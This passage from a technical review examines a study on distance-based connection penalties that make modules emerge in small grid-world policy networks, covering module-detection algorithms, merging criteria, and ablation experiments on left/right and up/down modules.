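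It is less certain why relocation recovers sparsity. One possible reason is that several short connections can add less to the penalty than one long one. At d<sub>s</sub> = 0.95, one connection of the maximum length with a weight of 1 adds 0.381, while seven vertical connections of the same weight add 0.342 in total. If a useful neuron is in the wrong place, the network may lower its penalty by replacing one long connection with several short ones, which makes it less sparse. Relocation can lower the penalty further by moving the neuron and keeping the single connection.

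The formula gives only limited support to the conjecture by Soligo and colleagues that distance weighting itself promotes sparsity. It penalises a neuron's longer connections more than its shortest one, but the difference is small for connections to nearby neurons. Between two layers of 32 neurons, with d<sub>s</sub> at 0.95, the factor for a neuron's second-shortest connection is only 1% higher than for its shortest, and for the tenth-shortest it is 24% higher. The pressure becomes strong only for connections that cross a large part of the network. The ablations compare finished networks, so they do not show whether this mechanism produced the differences.

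In another January comparison, Soligo and colleagues found that strengthening the connection cost reduced the return in much the same way as strengthening an L1 penalty. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from having fewer effective connections, and little from requiring them to be short.

### Training time

In the revised version, the connection cost and relocation together raise training time by 17%. The increase was 23% in the January version, mostly from calculating the penalty. Training an agent in that version took between 135 and 170 seconds on a single Nvidia 4090 graphics card, so the extra time was about half a minute at most. Nainani, by contrast, found that swaps made training much longer for an image classifier. These policy networks are an easy case because they are small. Both calculations grow quickly as layers get wider, since the penalty needs a distance for every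 weight and relocation compares the connections of many pairs of neurons.

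## Finding the modules automatically

In a small policy network, relocation usually leaves the neurons of a module close together, so a person can often see the modules in a diagram. This method is unreliable because the apparent grouping depends on the order of the neurons, and two people may draw the boundary in different places. Diagrams of larger networks also have too many lines to read, since two hidden layers of 256 neurons each have 65,536 weights between them. To intervene on a module, an experimenter needs an exact list of its neurons in order to change their parameters and no others. Soligo and colleagues therefore looked for an algorithm that could produce this list.

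### The Louvain algorithm

They started with the Louvain algorithm, which Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008), in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, designed for networks with millions of nodes. It looks for the division with the highest modularity score Q. Trying every division would take too long, so it improves a single division by small moves:

1. Put every node in a group of its own.
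2. Take one node out of its group and calculate how much Q would rise if it joined each neighbouring group. Move it to the best one, or put it back if no move raises Q.
3. Do the same for every other node, and keep going round until no single move raises Q.
4. Turn each group into one node. The connection between two new nodes gets the total weight of the connections between the two groups, and each new node keeps its group's internal weight as a loop to itself.
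5. Start again from step 1 on this smaller network, and stop when Q no longer rises.

When a lone node i joins a group C, Q changes by

$$\Delta Q = \frac{k_{i,C}}{m} - \frac{s_C\,k_i}{2m^2}$$

where k<sub>i,C</sub> is the weight between the node and the group, k<sub>i</sub> is the node's total connection weight, s<sub>C</sub> is the sum of these totals for the group, and m is the weight of all connections in the network. This calculation needs only local information, which makes the algorithm fast.

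In the earlier example, a link between nodes 3 and 4 connects two triangles, 1-2-3 and 4-5-6. Node 1 would raise Q by 0.102 by joining node 2 and by 0.082 by joining node 3, so it joins node 2. Node 3 then joins them. Joining the first triangle would lower Q by 0.071 for node 4, so it joins node 5 instead. Node 5 then leaves node 4 for node 6, because that gives a higher Q. In the second round, node 4 joins nodes 5 and 6, which completes the second triangle. Step 4 leaves two nodes, and merging them would lower Q by 0.36, so the algorithm stops.

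The result depends on the order in which the algorithm visits the nodes. Blondel and colleagues found in their early tests that the order had little effect on the final Q, but divisions with nearly the same Q can still place some nodes in different modules.

In a review, Blondel, Guillaume and Lambiotte (2023) point out that the algorithm has the same weaknesses as Q. It finds groups even in random networks, and it favours groups of a certain size. The 2008 paper illustrates the size problem with a ring of 30 tightly connected groups of five nodes, each joined to the next by one link. Q is 0.876 for the 30 groups but 0.888 when neighbouring groups are merged in pairs, so the algorithm merges them. In policy networks, it instead split groups that belonged together.

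### Why layers mislead the algorithm

In the January version of their paper, Soligo and colleagues ran Louvain on four policy networks, and it split the two visible modules into smaller pieces. Their reported Q values suggest the same problem. At a penalty strength of 0.0014, the mean Q was 340% above the no-penalty value of 0.12, or about 0.53. Q cannot exceed 0.5 for a division into two groups, so Louvain must have divided at least some of the networks into more than two.

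The trouble comes from the random baseline in Q, which includes connections that an MLP cannot have. Suppose a network with two hidden layers has the same total weight in each of its three sets of connections. The baseline puts 28% of the expected weight between neurons in the same layer and another 28% between non-adjacent layers, so more than half of it is where no connection can exist.

This makes cuts between layers look good. In the same example, suppose every neuron connects equally to all the neurons in the next layer, so there are no modules. Cutting the network between its hidden layers still gives a Q of 2/3 − 1/2, or about 0.17.

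Now suppose the network consists of two equal and completely separate modules. The correct division has a Q of 0.5. Cutting each module into two equally strong pieces gives

$$Q = (1 - b) - \frac{1}{4}$$

where b is the share of the weight that crosses the cuts. This is above 0.5 whenever b is less than a quarter. If less than a quarter of the weight lies between the hidden layers, Louvain can therefore get a higher score by splitting both modules there.

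Bipartite networks, which have two kinds of nodes and no links within a kind, have a similar problem. *Refinement for community structures of bipartite networks* notes that the standard baseline adds "meaningless negative values" to Q for the impossible links. *Modularity and community detection in bipartite networks* (Barber, 2007) proposed a baseline with expected links only between nodes of different kinds. An MLP is bipartite if the nodes in its odd layers are treated as one kind and those in its even layers as the other.

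But Barber's baseline would not be enough here. It still treats direct connections from inputs to outputs as possible in a network with two hidden layers, and it raises the score of the false cut in the example without modules from 0.17 to 0.22. A baseline with separate totals for each pair of adjacent layers would give that cut a score of 0. With this baseline, cutting through the two separate modules would also lower Q for any value of b. This would follow Blondel, Guillaume and Lambiotte's advice that the baseline should reflect how connections can form.

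Input neurons also cause a problem because they connect to many other neurons. In the January networks, the modules became independent in the later layers but still shared inputs. Louvain has to put each input in a single group, even if it connects strongly to both modules.

The baseline also tends to separate nodes with many strong connections. If two inputs each have a total connection weight of 10 in a network where m is 100, the expected weight between them is 10 × 10/200 = 0.5. Inputs never connect to each other, so putting these two in the same group always adds a negative term to Q, even if they serve the same module.

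### Splitting by the second eigenvector

The January remedy was a form of spectral partitioning, which finds groups of neurons using the eigenvectors of a table of the connection strengths between each pair of neurons. An eigenvector assigns each neuron a number. Replacing every neuron's number with the sum of its neighbours' numbers, weighted by connection strength, multiplies all the numbers by the same factor, called the eigenvalue.

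For the two triangles, the largest eigenvalue is 2.41, and all the numbers in its eigenvector have the same sign. The second largest is 1.73, and its eigenvector has the numbers 1, 1, 0.73, −0.73, −1 and −1 for nodes 1 to 6. For example, the numbers for node 3's neighbours are 1, 1 and −0.73, which add up to 1.27, or 1.73 times node 3's own 0.73. Soligo and colleagues sort the numbers in the second eigenvector and divide the neurons at the widest gap. Here the widest gap is between −0.73 and 0.73, so the cut separates the triangles.

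This method doesn't compare the network with a random baseline, and its groups matched the visible modules much better than Louvain's did. But a single cut always produces two groups, however many modules the network has. Using more eigenvectors would allow more groups, but someone would still have to choose how many to use. This choice is easy when a diagram clearly shows two modules, but it is hard in the large networks where automatic detection would be most useful.

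The split can also go wrong when the network does have two modules. If one has much stronger weights than the other, both of the largest eigenvalues may belong to it, and the split then divides that module. Every positive eigenvalue of a layered network also has a negative counterpart of the same size. Ranking eigenvalues by absolute value may therefore select the negative counterpart of the largest one, whose eigenvector separates odd layers from even ones.

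### Merging the pieces

The revised version goes back to Louvain and then adjusts the modules it finds. Soligo and colleagues set the input neurons aside, partition the rest of the network, and then assign the inputs to the resulting modules. Next they merge modules as long as this raises the sum of two measures, isolation and correlation alignment. Nobody has to choose the number of modules in advance.

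As a formula, the isolation of a module C is

$$I_C = \frac{w_C}{w_C + w_C^{\text{out}}}$$

where w<sub>C</sub> is the weight inside the module and w<sub>C</sub><sup>out</sup> is the weight that connects it to other modules. A triangle from the earlier example has three links inside and one leading out, so its isolation is 0.75. Isolation alone would be a poor guide to merging, because a single module that contains the whole network always scores 1.

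Correlation alignment compares the modules with a second division of the neurons, which groups those whose activations rise and fall together. Two neurons in the same layer can have correlated activations even though they never connect, so this division doesn't depend on connections that the architecture rules out.

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how well the two divisions agree. It looks at every pair of neurons. Let a be the number of pairs that are together in both divisions, b the number together only in the first, c the number together only in the second, and d the number apart in both. The formula that Soligo and colleagues print differs from the standard one, apparently by mistake. The standard formula, as in *Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs* (2019), is

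$$\text{ARI} = \frac{2(ad - bc)}{(a+b)(b+d) + (a+c)(c+d)}$$

Two identical divisions have an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of 1. According to *Generalized Measures for the Evaluation of Community Detection Methods* (2013), a score of 0 or less means that two divisions agree no better than random ones with the same group sizes. If one division puts everything in a single group and the other does not, the ARI is 0, so this measure counteracts isolation's bias towards one big module.

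In a small example with eight neurons, activity divides them into 1–4 and 5–8, but Louvain finds the pairs 1-2, 3-4, 5-6 and 7-8. The weight inside each pair is 4. The weight between 1-2 and 3-4 is 2, and so is the weight between 5-6 and 7-8. A connection of weight 1 joins 3-4 to 7-8. The table gives the average isolation of the modules in each division.

| Modules | Q | Isolation | ARI | Isolation + ARI |
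|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four pairs | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| Pairs 3-4 and 7-8 merged | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.76 |
| Pairs 1-2 and 3-4 merged | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 1.41 |
| Two modules, 1–4 and 5–8 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.91 |
| One module | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The procedure merges the four pairs into three modules and then two, and stops there. It rejects the merger of 3-4 with 7-8 because this would lower the ARI by more than it raised isolation. Q is highest for the four pairs, so maximising Q alone would not have produced the two modules.

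Averaged over three tasks with ten random seeds each, merging raised isolation from about 0.72 to 0.89 and the ARI from about 0.31 to 0.65. Soligo and colleagues report these gains as 16.8% and 33.7%, but those figures are percentage points. In relative terms, isolation rose by 23% and the ARI more than doubled. At an ARI of 0.65, the groupings based on weights and on activity still differ a fair amount.

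Large modules also affect the ARI much more than small ones, because they contain more pairs of neurons. A module of 40 neurons has 780 pairs and a module of five has only 10, so the score can be high even when the procedure gets a small module wrong.

### A gain that is partly built in

Soligo and colleagues judge the result of merging by the same two measures that merging optimises. The procedure accepts a merger only if the sum of the two rises, so the sum could not have fallen. One measure could have fallen while the other rose, so it is mildly encouraging that both rose on average. But some mergers would probably raise the sum by chance even in a network with no real modules.

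One independent check would be to apply the whole procedure to networks that should have no meaningful modules and see how much the scores rise. Another would be to form the modules using activity from some episodes and calculate the ARI on others, although this only guards against fitting chance patterns in the activity. The most direct check is to disable a module and see which actions the agent stops taking, since neither the isolation score nor the ARI measures the agent's behaviour.

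### Modules in ordinary networks

Earlier studies had developed similar controls for networks trained without a connection cost. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) used spectral clustering to divide image classifiers into groups and measured how much of each group's connection weight led out of it. They then shuffled the weights within each layer and measured again. Shuffling keeps the sparsity and sizes of the weights but destroys their arrangement, so a trained network has more structure than sparsity and sizes would explain only if less weight leads out of its groups than in its shuffled copies.

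Many networks passed this test, but often by a small margin. In one set of pruned MLPs that classified handwritten digits, each divided into four groups, an average of 50% of a group's connection weight led out of it, compared with 51% after shuffling. With dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, the figure was 46%, compared with 51% after shuffling. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the study, describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". With only two groups, none of the digit or clothing classifiers was significantly more clusterable than its shuffled copies. Ordinary training is therefore unlikely to produce a clear split into two modules, at least in image classifiers.

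Filan and colleagues also tried a penalty that encourages clusters directly, without giving neurons positions. Here they divided each network into 12 groups. The table shows averages over ten small digit classifiers of each kind.

| Training | Weight leading out | After shuffling | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 84% | 84% | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
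| No penalty, pruned | 59% | 62% | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Penalty | 74% | 68% | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| Penalty, pruned | 46% | 53% | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

Filan and colleagues conclude that the penalty made networks more clusterable both in absolute terms and relative to shuffled copies, though the relative result holds only after pruning. Without pruning, the penalised networks had less weight leading out of their groups than ordinary networks did, but their shuffled copies had even less. The sizes of the weights had changed so that almost any arrangement of them looked more clustered. L1 and L2 penalties had a similar effect in larger MLPs before pruning.

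The same could happen with a distance penalty, which also makes networks sparse. To rule it out, Soligo and colleagues could shuffle the weights in each layer of their policy networks, record the activity of these networks on the same observations, and run the full merging procedure on both the original and shuffled networks.

Filan and colleagues looked only at weights. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether such clusters have distinctive functions. They removed one cluster at a time from a layer and compared the drop in accuracy with the drops from removing 19 random groups of the same size from that layer. An unusually large number of clusters were important, but the typical cluster often mattered no more than a random group, and in some networks it mattered less. Removing a cluster also did not reduce accuracy on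 particular image classes more selectively than removing random neurons did. In another test, a single image could often excite a whole cluster more strongly than a random group, which suggests that the cluster's neurons respond to related features.

Clusters based on weights did about as well in these tests as clusters based on correlated activity. This result gives some support to looking for functional modules in the weights, but it doesn't show how much using activity helps when Soligo and colleagues merge their modules.

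In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) object to clustering neurons. They argue that modules should be sought in the weights, because two functions can use the same neuron but different weights. They froze a trained network, chose one of its subtasks, and learned which weights could be removed without the network failing at that subtask. The remaining weights are the subtask's module. This method ties each module to a function from the start, but the researcher has to know which function to look for.

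Csordás and colleagues trained a network to add two pairs of numbers, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. The network learned addition twice, in mostly different weights, rather than learning it once and using it for both pairs, which would have been more efficient. In an MLP, removing the weights for the first pair reduced accuracy on that pair from 100% to 20%, while accuracy on the second pair was still 94%. When they trained networks to add or multiply using the same inputs and outputs, the two operations shared more weights, especially in the first and last layers. Weight sharing depended more on where the functions' inputs and outputs were than on how similar the functions were.

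The network that added two pairs had no connection cost, yet its two functions were almost independent. A policy network that handles horizontal and vertical movement through different inputs and outputs may therefore partly separate them without any penalty, even if its diagram does not show it. Applying the same weight-removal test to policies trained with and without the distance penalty would show how much of the separation comes from the penalty.

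## Grid agents that avoid moving obstacles

Soligo and colleagues first tried their penalty on an agent that has to reach a goal without hitting any of three moving balls. Each episode starts with the agent, the goal and the balls in random cells of a 4 × 4 grid. At each time step, the agent moves one cell left, right, up or down, and each ball takes a random step. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, hits a ball or has taken 100 steps.

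The policy network receives eight numbers, the horizontal and vertical positions of the goal and the three balls relative to the agent. If the goal is two cells to the right and one up, its two numbers are 2 and 1. The network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons and four outputs, one for each move, which makes 1,476 weights and biases in total. The settings in the January version list a hidden size of 64, which matches this description if it counts both layers together.

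The revised version of the study adds a task on a three-dimensional grid of 3 × 3 × 2 cells. The grid has only 18 cells, so the task tests the agent's ability to move in a third direction more than its ability to handle a larger world.

Both tasks simplify a standard one, which Farama Foundation's *Dynamic Obstacles* describes.

| | Standard task | 4 × 4 task |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Contents of the 7 × 7 cells in view, and the direction the agent faces | Eight coordinates relative to the agent |
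| Moves | Turn left, turn right, go forward | Left, right, up, down |
| Reward at the goal | 1, minus up to 0.9 for the time taken | 1 |
| Reward for hitting a ball | −1 | 0 |

The reward at the goal follows *NAVIX* (Pignatelli, Liesen and colleagues, 2024), a fast reimplementation of these grid environments. NAVIX keeps the −1 penalty for a collision, but the 4 × 4 task has no such penalty, so the agent has reason to avoid the balls only because a collision ends its chance of reaching the goal. Suppose a shortcut has a 10% risk of collision and otherwise leads straight to the goal, while a safe detour is worth 0.85 after discounting. The shortcut is worth 0.9, so the agent should take it. A penalty of −1 would lower its value to 0.8, making the detour better.

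### What the task allows to separate

An agent heading for the goal can treat each axis separately, using the goal's horizontal position to choose between left and right and its vertical position to choose between up and down.

Avoiding a ball is harder to split this way, because whether a horizontal move is safe depends on both of the ball's coordinates. Suppose the agent is in the bottom left corner, at (0, 0), and the goal is at (2, 2). Moving right is dangerous if a ball is at (1, 0) but safe if the ball is at (1, 3). The ball's horizontal coordinate is 1 in both cases, so a left/right module that receives only horizontal coordinates has to give "right" the same value in both.

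A completely split network can still avoid some collisions, because the four moves compete in the final step. If z<sub>a</sub> is the output value for move a, the probability of choosing it is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Suppose the left/right module gives "right" a value of 1, and the up/down module gives "up" a value of 2 when a ball is in the agent's row and 0 otherwise. Choosing between these two moves, the agent picks "up" 73% of the time when the ball is at (1, 0) and 27% of the time when it is at (1, 3). But it also picks "up" 73% of the time when the ball is at (3, 0), three cells away in the same row, where it poses no immediate danger. A module needs both coordinates of each ball to tell these cases apart reliably.

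A penalty on connections should therefore easily separate the goal-seeking part of the policy, but have trouble separating the part that avoids obstacles.

### A network under a rising penalty

The January version compares networks trained from the same random seed at several penalty strengths. With λ at 0, the diagram is a dense tangle. As λ rises, the network first splits in its later layers, where the connections between the two hidden layers and those from the second hidden layer to the outputs form two parallel groups. The first layer of weights stays mixed until λ is higher, so both groups still share some inputs. Under stronger penalties, connections from the goal's coordinates displace those from the obstacles' coordinates.

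This order fits the geometry of the task. Both modules use the balls' coordinates, so the policy needs shared inputs more than any other link between the modules. When the penalty becomes strong enough to remove inputs, the goal's position is more useful than any one ball's, because the goal matters at every step and a ball matters only when it is near. A very tidy diagram may therefore come from an agent that has partly stopped taking obstacles into account, which anyone auditing a policy for safety would want to know.

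In one network trained at λ = 0.0007, the inputs after relocation were, from left to right, the goal's horizontal coordinate, the three balls' horizontal coordinates, their vertical coordinates, and the goal's vertical coordinate. The outputs below them were right, left, down and up. A random order would have a 1 in 210 chance of putting all the horizontal inputs on one side and both horizontal moves on that same side. The balls' coordinates are in the middle, where connections to both modules are shorter, but one network is too little evidence to conclude much from that.

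Soligo and colleagues trained ten seeds at each penalty strength λ in the January version. Two modules became visible when the modularity score Q reached about 0.4. This first happened at λ = 0.0004 and occurred in every seed above 0.0014, where the mean Q was 340% higher than its unpenalised value of 0.12. Q and the mean return both levelled off between 0.0016 and 0.0026, and performance began to collapse at 0.0028.

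A Q of 0.4 would not by itself be convincing evidence of separate functions. In an early version of the two-digit experiment, Béna and Goodman (2021, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*) used three measures of specialisation, and two of them started to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49.

### The loss in performance

The figures from the two versions of the study should not be pooled, because only the returns in the revised version come from networks that had been pruned and fine-tuned.

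| | January, 4 × 4 | Revised, 4 × 4 | Revised, 3 × 3 × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in mean return | 13.7% when modules first appear, 20.6% when they appear in every seed | 11.4% | 12.5% |
| Reduction in parameters | 85%, with no further loss of return | 90.5% | 96.5% |

These are relative falls in the success rate, which makes them look milder than they are. If an ordinary agent reaches the goal in 85% of episodes, a 20.6% fall lowers that to 67% and more than doubles the failure rate, from 15% to 33%. An 11.4% fall raises the failure rate to about 25%. This is a considerable loss of performance on a task whose only difficulty is avoiding obstacles.

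The revised method does seem to cost less, but the comparison can't tell which of the changes to the penalty and the training helped.

Only about 140 of the 4 × 4 network's 1,476 parameters remain. This reduction is impressive, and probably more useful to a human reader than the split itself. A patient person could trace every remaining parameter, though understanding what they compute together would still take some work.

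### Disabling one module

To find out what a module does, Soligo and colleagues change its parameters in a trained network and watch how the agent behaves. They set all the module's weights and biases to a large negative value (−5 in the January version). The revised version adds a second intervention, which reverses the sign of every parameter.

Reversing the signs of a module's weights disrupts what it computes but keeps the weights the same size. If the activation function replaces negative sums with zero, reversal silences a neuron whose sum was 0.8, because the sum becomes −0.8, and activates one whose sum was −0.4. Setting every weight to −5 also disrupts the computation, but it makes the weights far larger in magnitude than usual.

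The January version describes only the network trained at λ = 0.0007 in detail. The table shows its behaviour over 1,000 episodes. The three columns on the right give the chance that a single step ends the episode in failure, the chance that it ends in success, and the share of episodes that end in success. The per-step figures for the original network are averages over its four moves.

| Network | Up | Down | Left | Right | Failure per step | Success per step | Successful episodes |
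|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24% | 24% | 26% | 25% | 9.5% | 21% | 68.8% |
| Module 1 disabled | 49% | 51% | 0% | 0% | 8% | 1% | 15.1% |
| Module 2 disabled | 0% | 0% | 47% | 53% | 8% | 2% | 17.6% |

Disabling module 1 removes all movement left and right, and disabling module 2 removes all movement up and down. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one function but spares another, and damage to a second region does the reverse. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) calls it the gold standard for establishing modularity because it shows that two functions rely on separable parts, not just that they activate different neurons.

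The separation in three dimensions is less complete. Disabling the module for forward and backward movement reduced these moves from 36.1% of all moves to 6.3%. So either some of the control over this axis lies outside the module, or the intervention leaves part of the module working.

### Safer steps and more failures

On the project page for the revised version, Soligo and colleagues write that disabling a module does not increase the failure rate along the remaining axes, and they take this as evidence of a high level of functional independence. In the January table, the failure rate per step falls slightly, from 9.5% to 8%, but the share of episodes that end in failure rises from 31% to 85% when module 1 is disabled and to 82% when module 2 is disabled.

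Both figures are correct. If a step ends in failure with probability f and in success with probability s, and the time limit hardly ever matters, the share of failed episodes is

$$\frac{f}{f + s}$$

For the original network, this is 0.095/(0.095 + 0.213), or 31%. With module 1 disabled, f is 0.08 and s is about 0.014, which gives 85%. The agent is then a little safer at each step but seldom reaches the goal, so it stays among the balls for longer. The average episode lasts about three steps with the original network and nearly eleven with module 1 disabled.

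The failure rate per step is a better measure of whether the remaining module still works, because the success rate per episode depends heavily on the grid's geometry. An agent that cannot move sideways can reach only the goals in its own column, which occupy 3 of the 15 other cells, so no policy could succeed more than 20% of the time. Success rates of 15.1% and 17.6% look good compared with that maximum.

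An agent that steps up or down at random, stays where it is when it runs into a wall, and has an 8% risk of failure at each step would still reach about two thirds of the goals in its column, or 13% of all goals. With 1,000 episodes, the sampling error is about one percentage point, so the left/right module's success rate (17.6%) is clearly better than this, but the up/down module's (15.1%) may not be. The success rates are therefore only modest evidence that each remaining module still aims for the goal.

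The evidence that the disabled agents still avoid obstacles is stronger. With three balls on 16 cells, an agent that ignored the balls would hit one on roughly 15 to 20% of its steps, depending on how the simulation handles walls and collisions. The disabled agents failed on 8%. Letting the same agent choose at random between its two remaining moves would give a measured baseline, which would be better than this estimate.

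Another, subtler problem with comparing failure rates before and after the intervention is that the two agents face different situations. The original agent is often on its way to a goal and may have good reason to take a risk, while the disabled one mostly moves up and down one column. It would be fairer to give both networks the same observations and compare their preferences between the remaining moves. The 4 × 4 grid has only about half a million possible arrangements at the start of an episode, so a computer could check them all.

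In the three-dimensional task, the share of failed episodes rose from 23% to 60% in one case. On average, setting a module to a large negative value lowered the return by about 40% according to the table, or 36% according to the text. This fall is much smaller than in January, partly because of the grid's shape. An agent that cannot move along the axis of length 2 can still reach 8 of the 17 other cells (47%), and one that cannot move along an axis of length 3 can reach 29%. The agent also benefits from the few moves it can still make along the disabled axis.

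A failure can also be a timeout rather than a collision. Some rows of the revised tables show about 1% failure and 99% continuation per step. An agent with these rates lasts 100 steps on average, which is exactly the time limit, so these agents probably ran out of time without hitting anything. The difference matters for an audit because a single failure rate counts a robot that stops making progress the same as one that drives into people.

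### Actions that disappear by construction

The most striking entries in the January table, the zeros, are also the least informative. If a module includes the output neurons for left and right, the intervention sets their biases and the weights that reach them from the module to −5. Suppose hidden activations are never negative. These weights can then only lower the two output values, and the bias alone puts them at −5. If "up" and "down" have values of 0, the probability of moving left or right is

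$$\frac{2e^{-5}}{2 + 2e^{-5}} \approx 0.7\%$$

The same would happen in a network with no modules. Setting the biases of the left and right outputs to −5 and the weights into them to zero in an ordinary dense policy network would make the agent almost stop moving sideways. It would still choose between up and down as well as before, because each output has its own weights in the last layer. An experimenter who looked only at the actions would see a perfect double dissociation, produced entirely by the output layer.

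The intervention does test whether the surviving module depends on the disabled module's hidden neurons. It also sets those neurons' parameters to −5, which either silences them or drives them to extreme values. If the up/down module relied on their signals, its choices should get worse. The low failure rate suggests that it does not rely on them much. The evidence of independence is therefore the quality of the remaining moves, rather than the disappearance of the others.

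The 6.3% of forward and backward moves that remained in three dimensions show that the suppression is not always complete. This may be because connections from other modules into these outputs keep their original values and can still raise the outputs.

### Interventions on hidden neurons

A more demanding experiment would change only the module's hidden neurons and leave its output neurons alone, so that the agent could still move in all four directions. If the hidden neurons handle horizontal movement, the agent's choices between left and right should stop depending on where the goal is, while its choices between up and down should stay the same. In an entangled network, both kinds of choice would get worse.

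The experimenter can go further and change the neurons' activations instead of their parameters. Suppose the goal is two cells to the right and one up, and the agent prefers to go right. The experimenter runs the network on a second observation, with the goal two cells to the left and everything else unchanged, and copies the hidden activations of the left/right module from the second run into the first. Now the agent should prefer to go left, and the ratio

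$$\frac{P(\text{up})}{P(\text{down})} = e^{z_{\text{up}} - z_{\text{down}}}$$

should not change. Nainani used the same kind of copying to find circuits in digit classifiers. It would show what information the module carries, whereas disabling a module shows only that the agent needs it for something.

Soligo and colleagues changed parameters because it is easy to implement, but they say that changing activations may offer greater insight, especially where the modules are more complicated, because it can keep the activations within their natural range. Parameters of −5 are well outside the range the network had in training, so its response may be weak evidence of how it normally works. They also expect the balance between modularity, sparsity and performance to vary between tasks.

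Testing hidden groups separately can show that a diagram is misleading. In *Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a network that balances a pole on a cart had two hidden modules between its controller and its action neurons. With only the route through these modules left, returns fell to between 10 and 32, about the level of random play (22.8), so the policy had depended on the direct connections from the controller to the action neurons.

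Looking for functions neuron by neuron can also miss modules that exist. Suppose one hidden neuron's activation is the sum of the goal's horizontal and vertical coordinates, and another's is the difference. Each neuron depends on both coordinates, but adding their activations gives twice the horizontal coordinate. An experimenter could therefore subtract that combination to remove the horizontal information and leave the vertical information intact.

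Saha and colleagues searched for such combinations in recurrent networks that had learned 11 cognitive tasks. They chose two tasks with no computation in common: responding in the opposite direction from a stimulus, and picking the stronger of two stimuli. With one type of activation function, removing selected neurons gave a double dissociation score of 0.00. Removing combinations found by rotating the activations gave 0.37, and allowing more general linear combinations gave 0.47. An ordinary policy network with a Q of 0.12 might therefore already handle the two axes separately, in combinations of neurons that no diagram of the weights would show. The penalty would then make an existing separation visible instead of creating it. The grid experiments cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because the published January interventions cover only a penalised network.

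### Coordinates that arrive already separated

Much of the split may come from how the task's inputs and outputs are defined. Four of the eight inputs are horizontal coordinates and four are vertical. Two of the outputs move the agent horizontally and two vertically. To form a left/right module and an up/down module, the network only has to avoid mixing the horizontal and vertical inputs, which it already receives separately.

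Csordás and colleagues trained a network to add two pairs of numbers, and it kept the two additions mostly separate without any penalty. The coordinates in the grid task are similar, except that communication between the two halves can help the agent avoid the balls.

However, separate inputs do not guarantee separate modules, as Béna and Goodman showed with their two-digit networks. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) notes that ordinary gradient training tends not to find modular solutions even for modular tasks. Separate inputs are not always necessary either, since *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) reports modules in networks where five arithmetic rules share the same inputs and differ only in their outputs. So the split probably comes from the penalty, with the coordinate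 inputs making it much easier.

The range of situations in the task may also encourage modularity. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) develops a theory of when neurons each encode a single variable. In an idealised network with nonnegative activations and a penalty on energy use, this happens when the possible combinations of the variables' values are sufficiently spread out, even if the variables are not statistically independent. On the 4 × 4 grid, the goal can be up to three cells away in either direction along each axis, and every combination of horizontal and vertical offsets occurs except (0, 0), where the agent would already be at the goal. These combinations are about as spread out as they can be for two variables. In a world of narrow diagonal corridors, the two offsets would rise and fall together, and the theory would give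 less reason to expect separate neurons for each.

One could measure the effect of the input format by replacing each pair of coordinates with their sum and difference. A goal at (2, 1) would become (3, 1). The network would lose no information, because half of 3 + 1 is the horizontal coordinate and half of 3 − 1 is the vertical one, but every input would matter to both axes. If the later layers still split into left/right and up/down, the moves would be enough to cause the split. If the split disappeared, or appeared only with a much larger loss of return, the original coordinates must have contributed a lot to the split.

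Giving the network the grid itself as input would be a harder test. Pignatelli and colleagues provide observations with one number per cell (16 inputs here) and images with 32 × 32 pixels per cell (49,152 inputs). No cell belongs to only one axis, so a left/right module and an up/down module would each need information from the whole grid. The distance penalty would then discourage two modules that both connect to every input, and might favour shared neurons that first compute the positions of objects.

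The moves matter as much as the observations. In the standard task, the agent turns left or right and goes forward, and "forward" can mean any of the four directions depending on which way the agent faces, so no output belongs to the horizontal or the vertical axis. A network trained on that task might still form modules, but there is little reason to expect one for each axis, and someone inspecting the network couldn't guess what the modules do from the output labels.

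## Agents that choose a key or play Pong

In the obstacle tasks, the observation already separates horizontal from vertical coordinates. Soligo and colleagues also trained agents on two tasks that divide less neatly. In one, the agent moves around a grid with more than one key and must reach the key that its observation marks as the target. In the other, it plays Pong, the video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth.

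### An input that both modules need

The key network splits into a left/right module and an up/down module, much like the obstacle network. But the input that identifies the target stays connected to both modules at every penalty strength λ.

An example with two keys shows why. Let the target input t be 0 for the red key and 1 for the blue one. The agent then has to cover the distances

$$x = (1-t)\,x_{\text{red}} + t\,x_{\text{blue}}, \qquad y = (1-t)\,y_{\text{red}} + t\,y_{\text{blue}}$$

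Both formulas include the target input. Without it, the left/right module would have two horizontal distances and nothing to indicate which one matters.

The rest of the computation can be separate. If the distances range from −3 to 3, and σ replaces negative sums with zero, two hidden neurons are enough for the horizontal axis:

$$x = \sigma(x_{\text{red}} + 3 - 6t) + \sigma(x_{\text{blue}} - 3 + 6t) - 3$$

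The second neuron outputs 0 when t is 0, leaving x<sub>red</sub>, and the first outputs 0 when t is 1, leaving x<sub>blue</sub>. Two more neurons do the same for the vertical axis, so no hidden neuron has to handle both axes.

So the shared input is a correct result, as it would be for the toy agent if it had only one speed sensor. A penalty strong enough to separate the key network completely would leave one module without the input it needs to choose between the keys.

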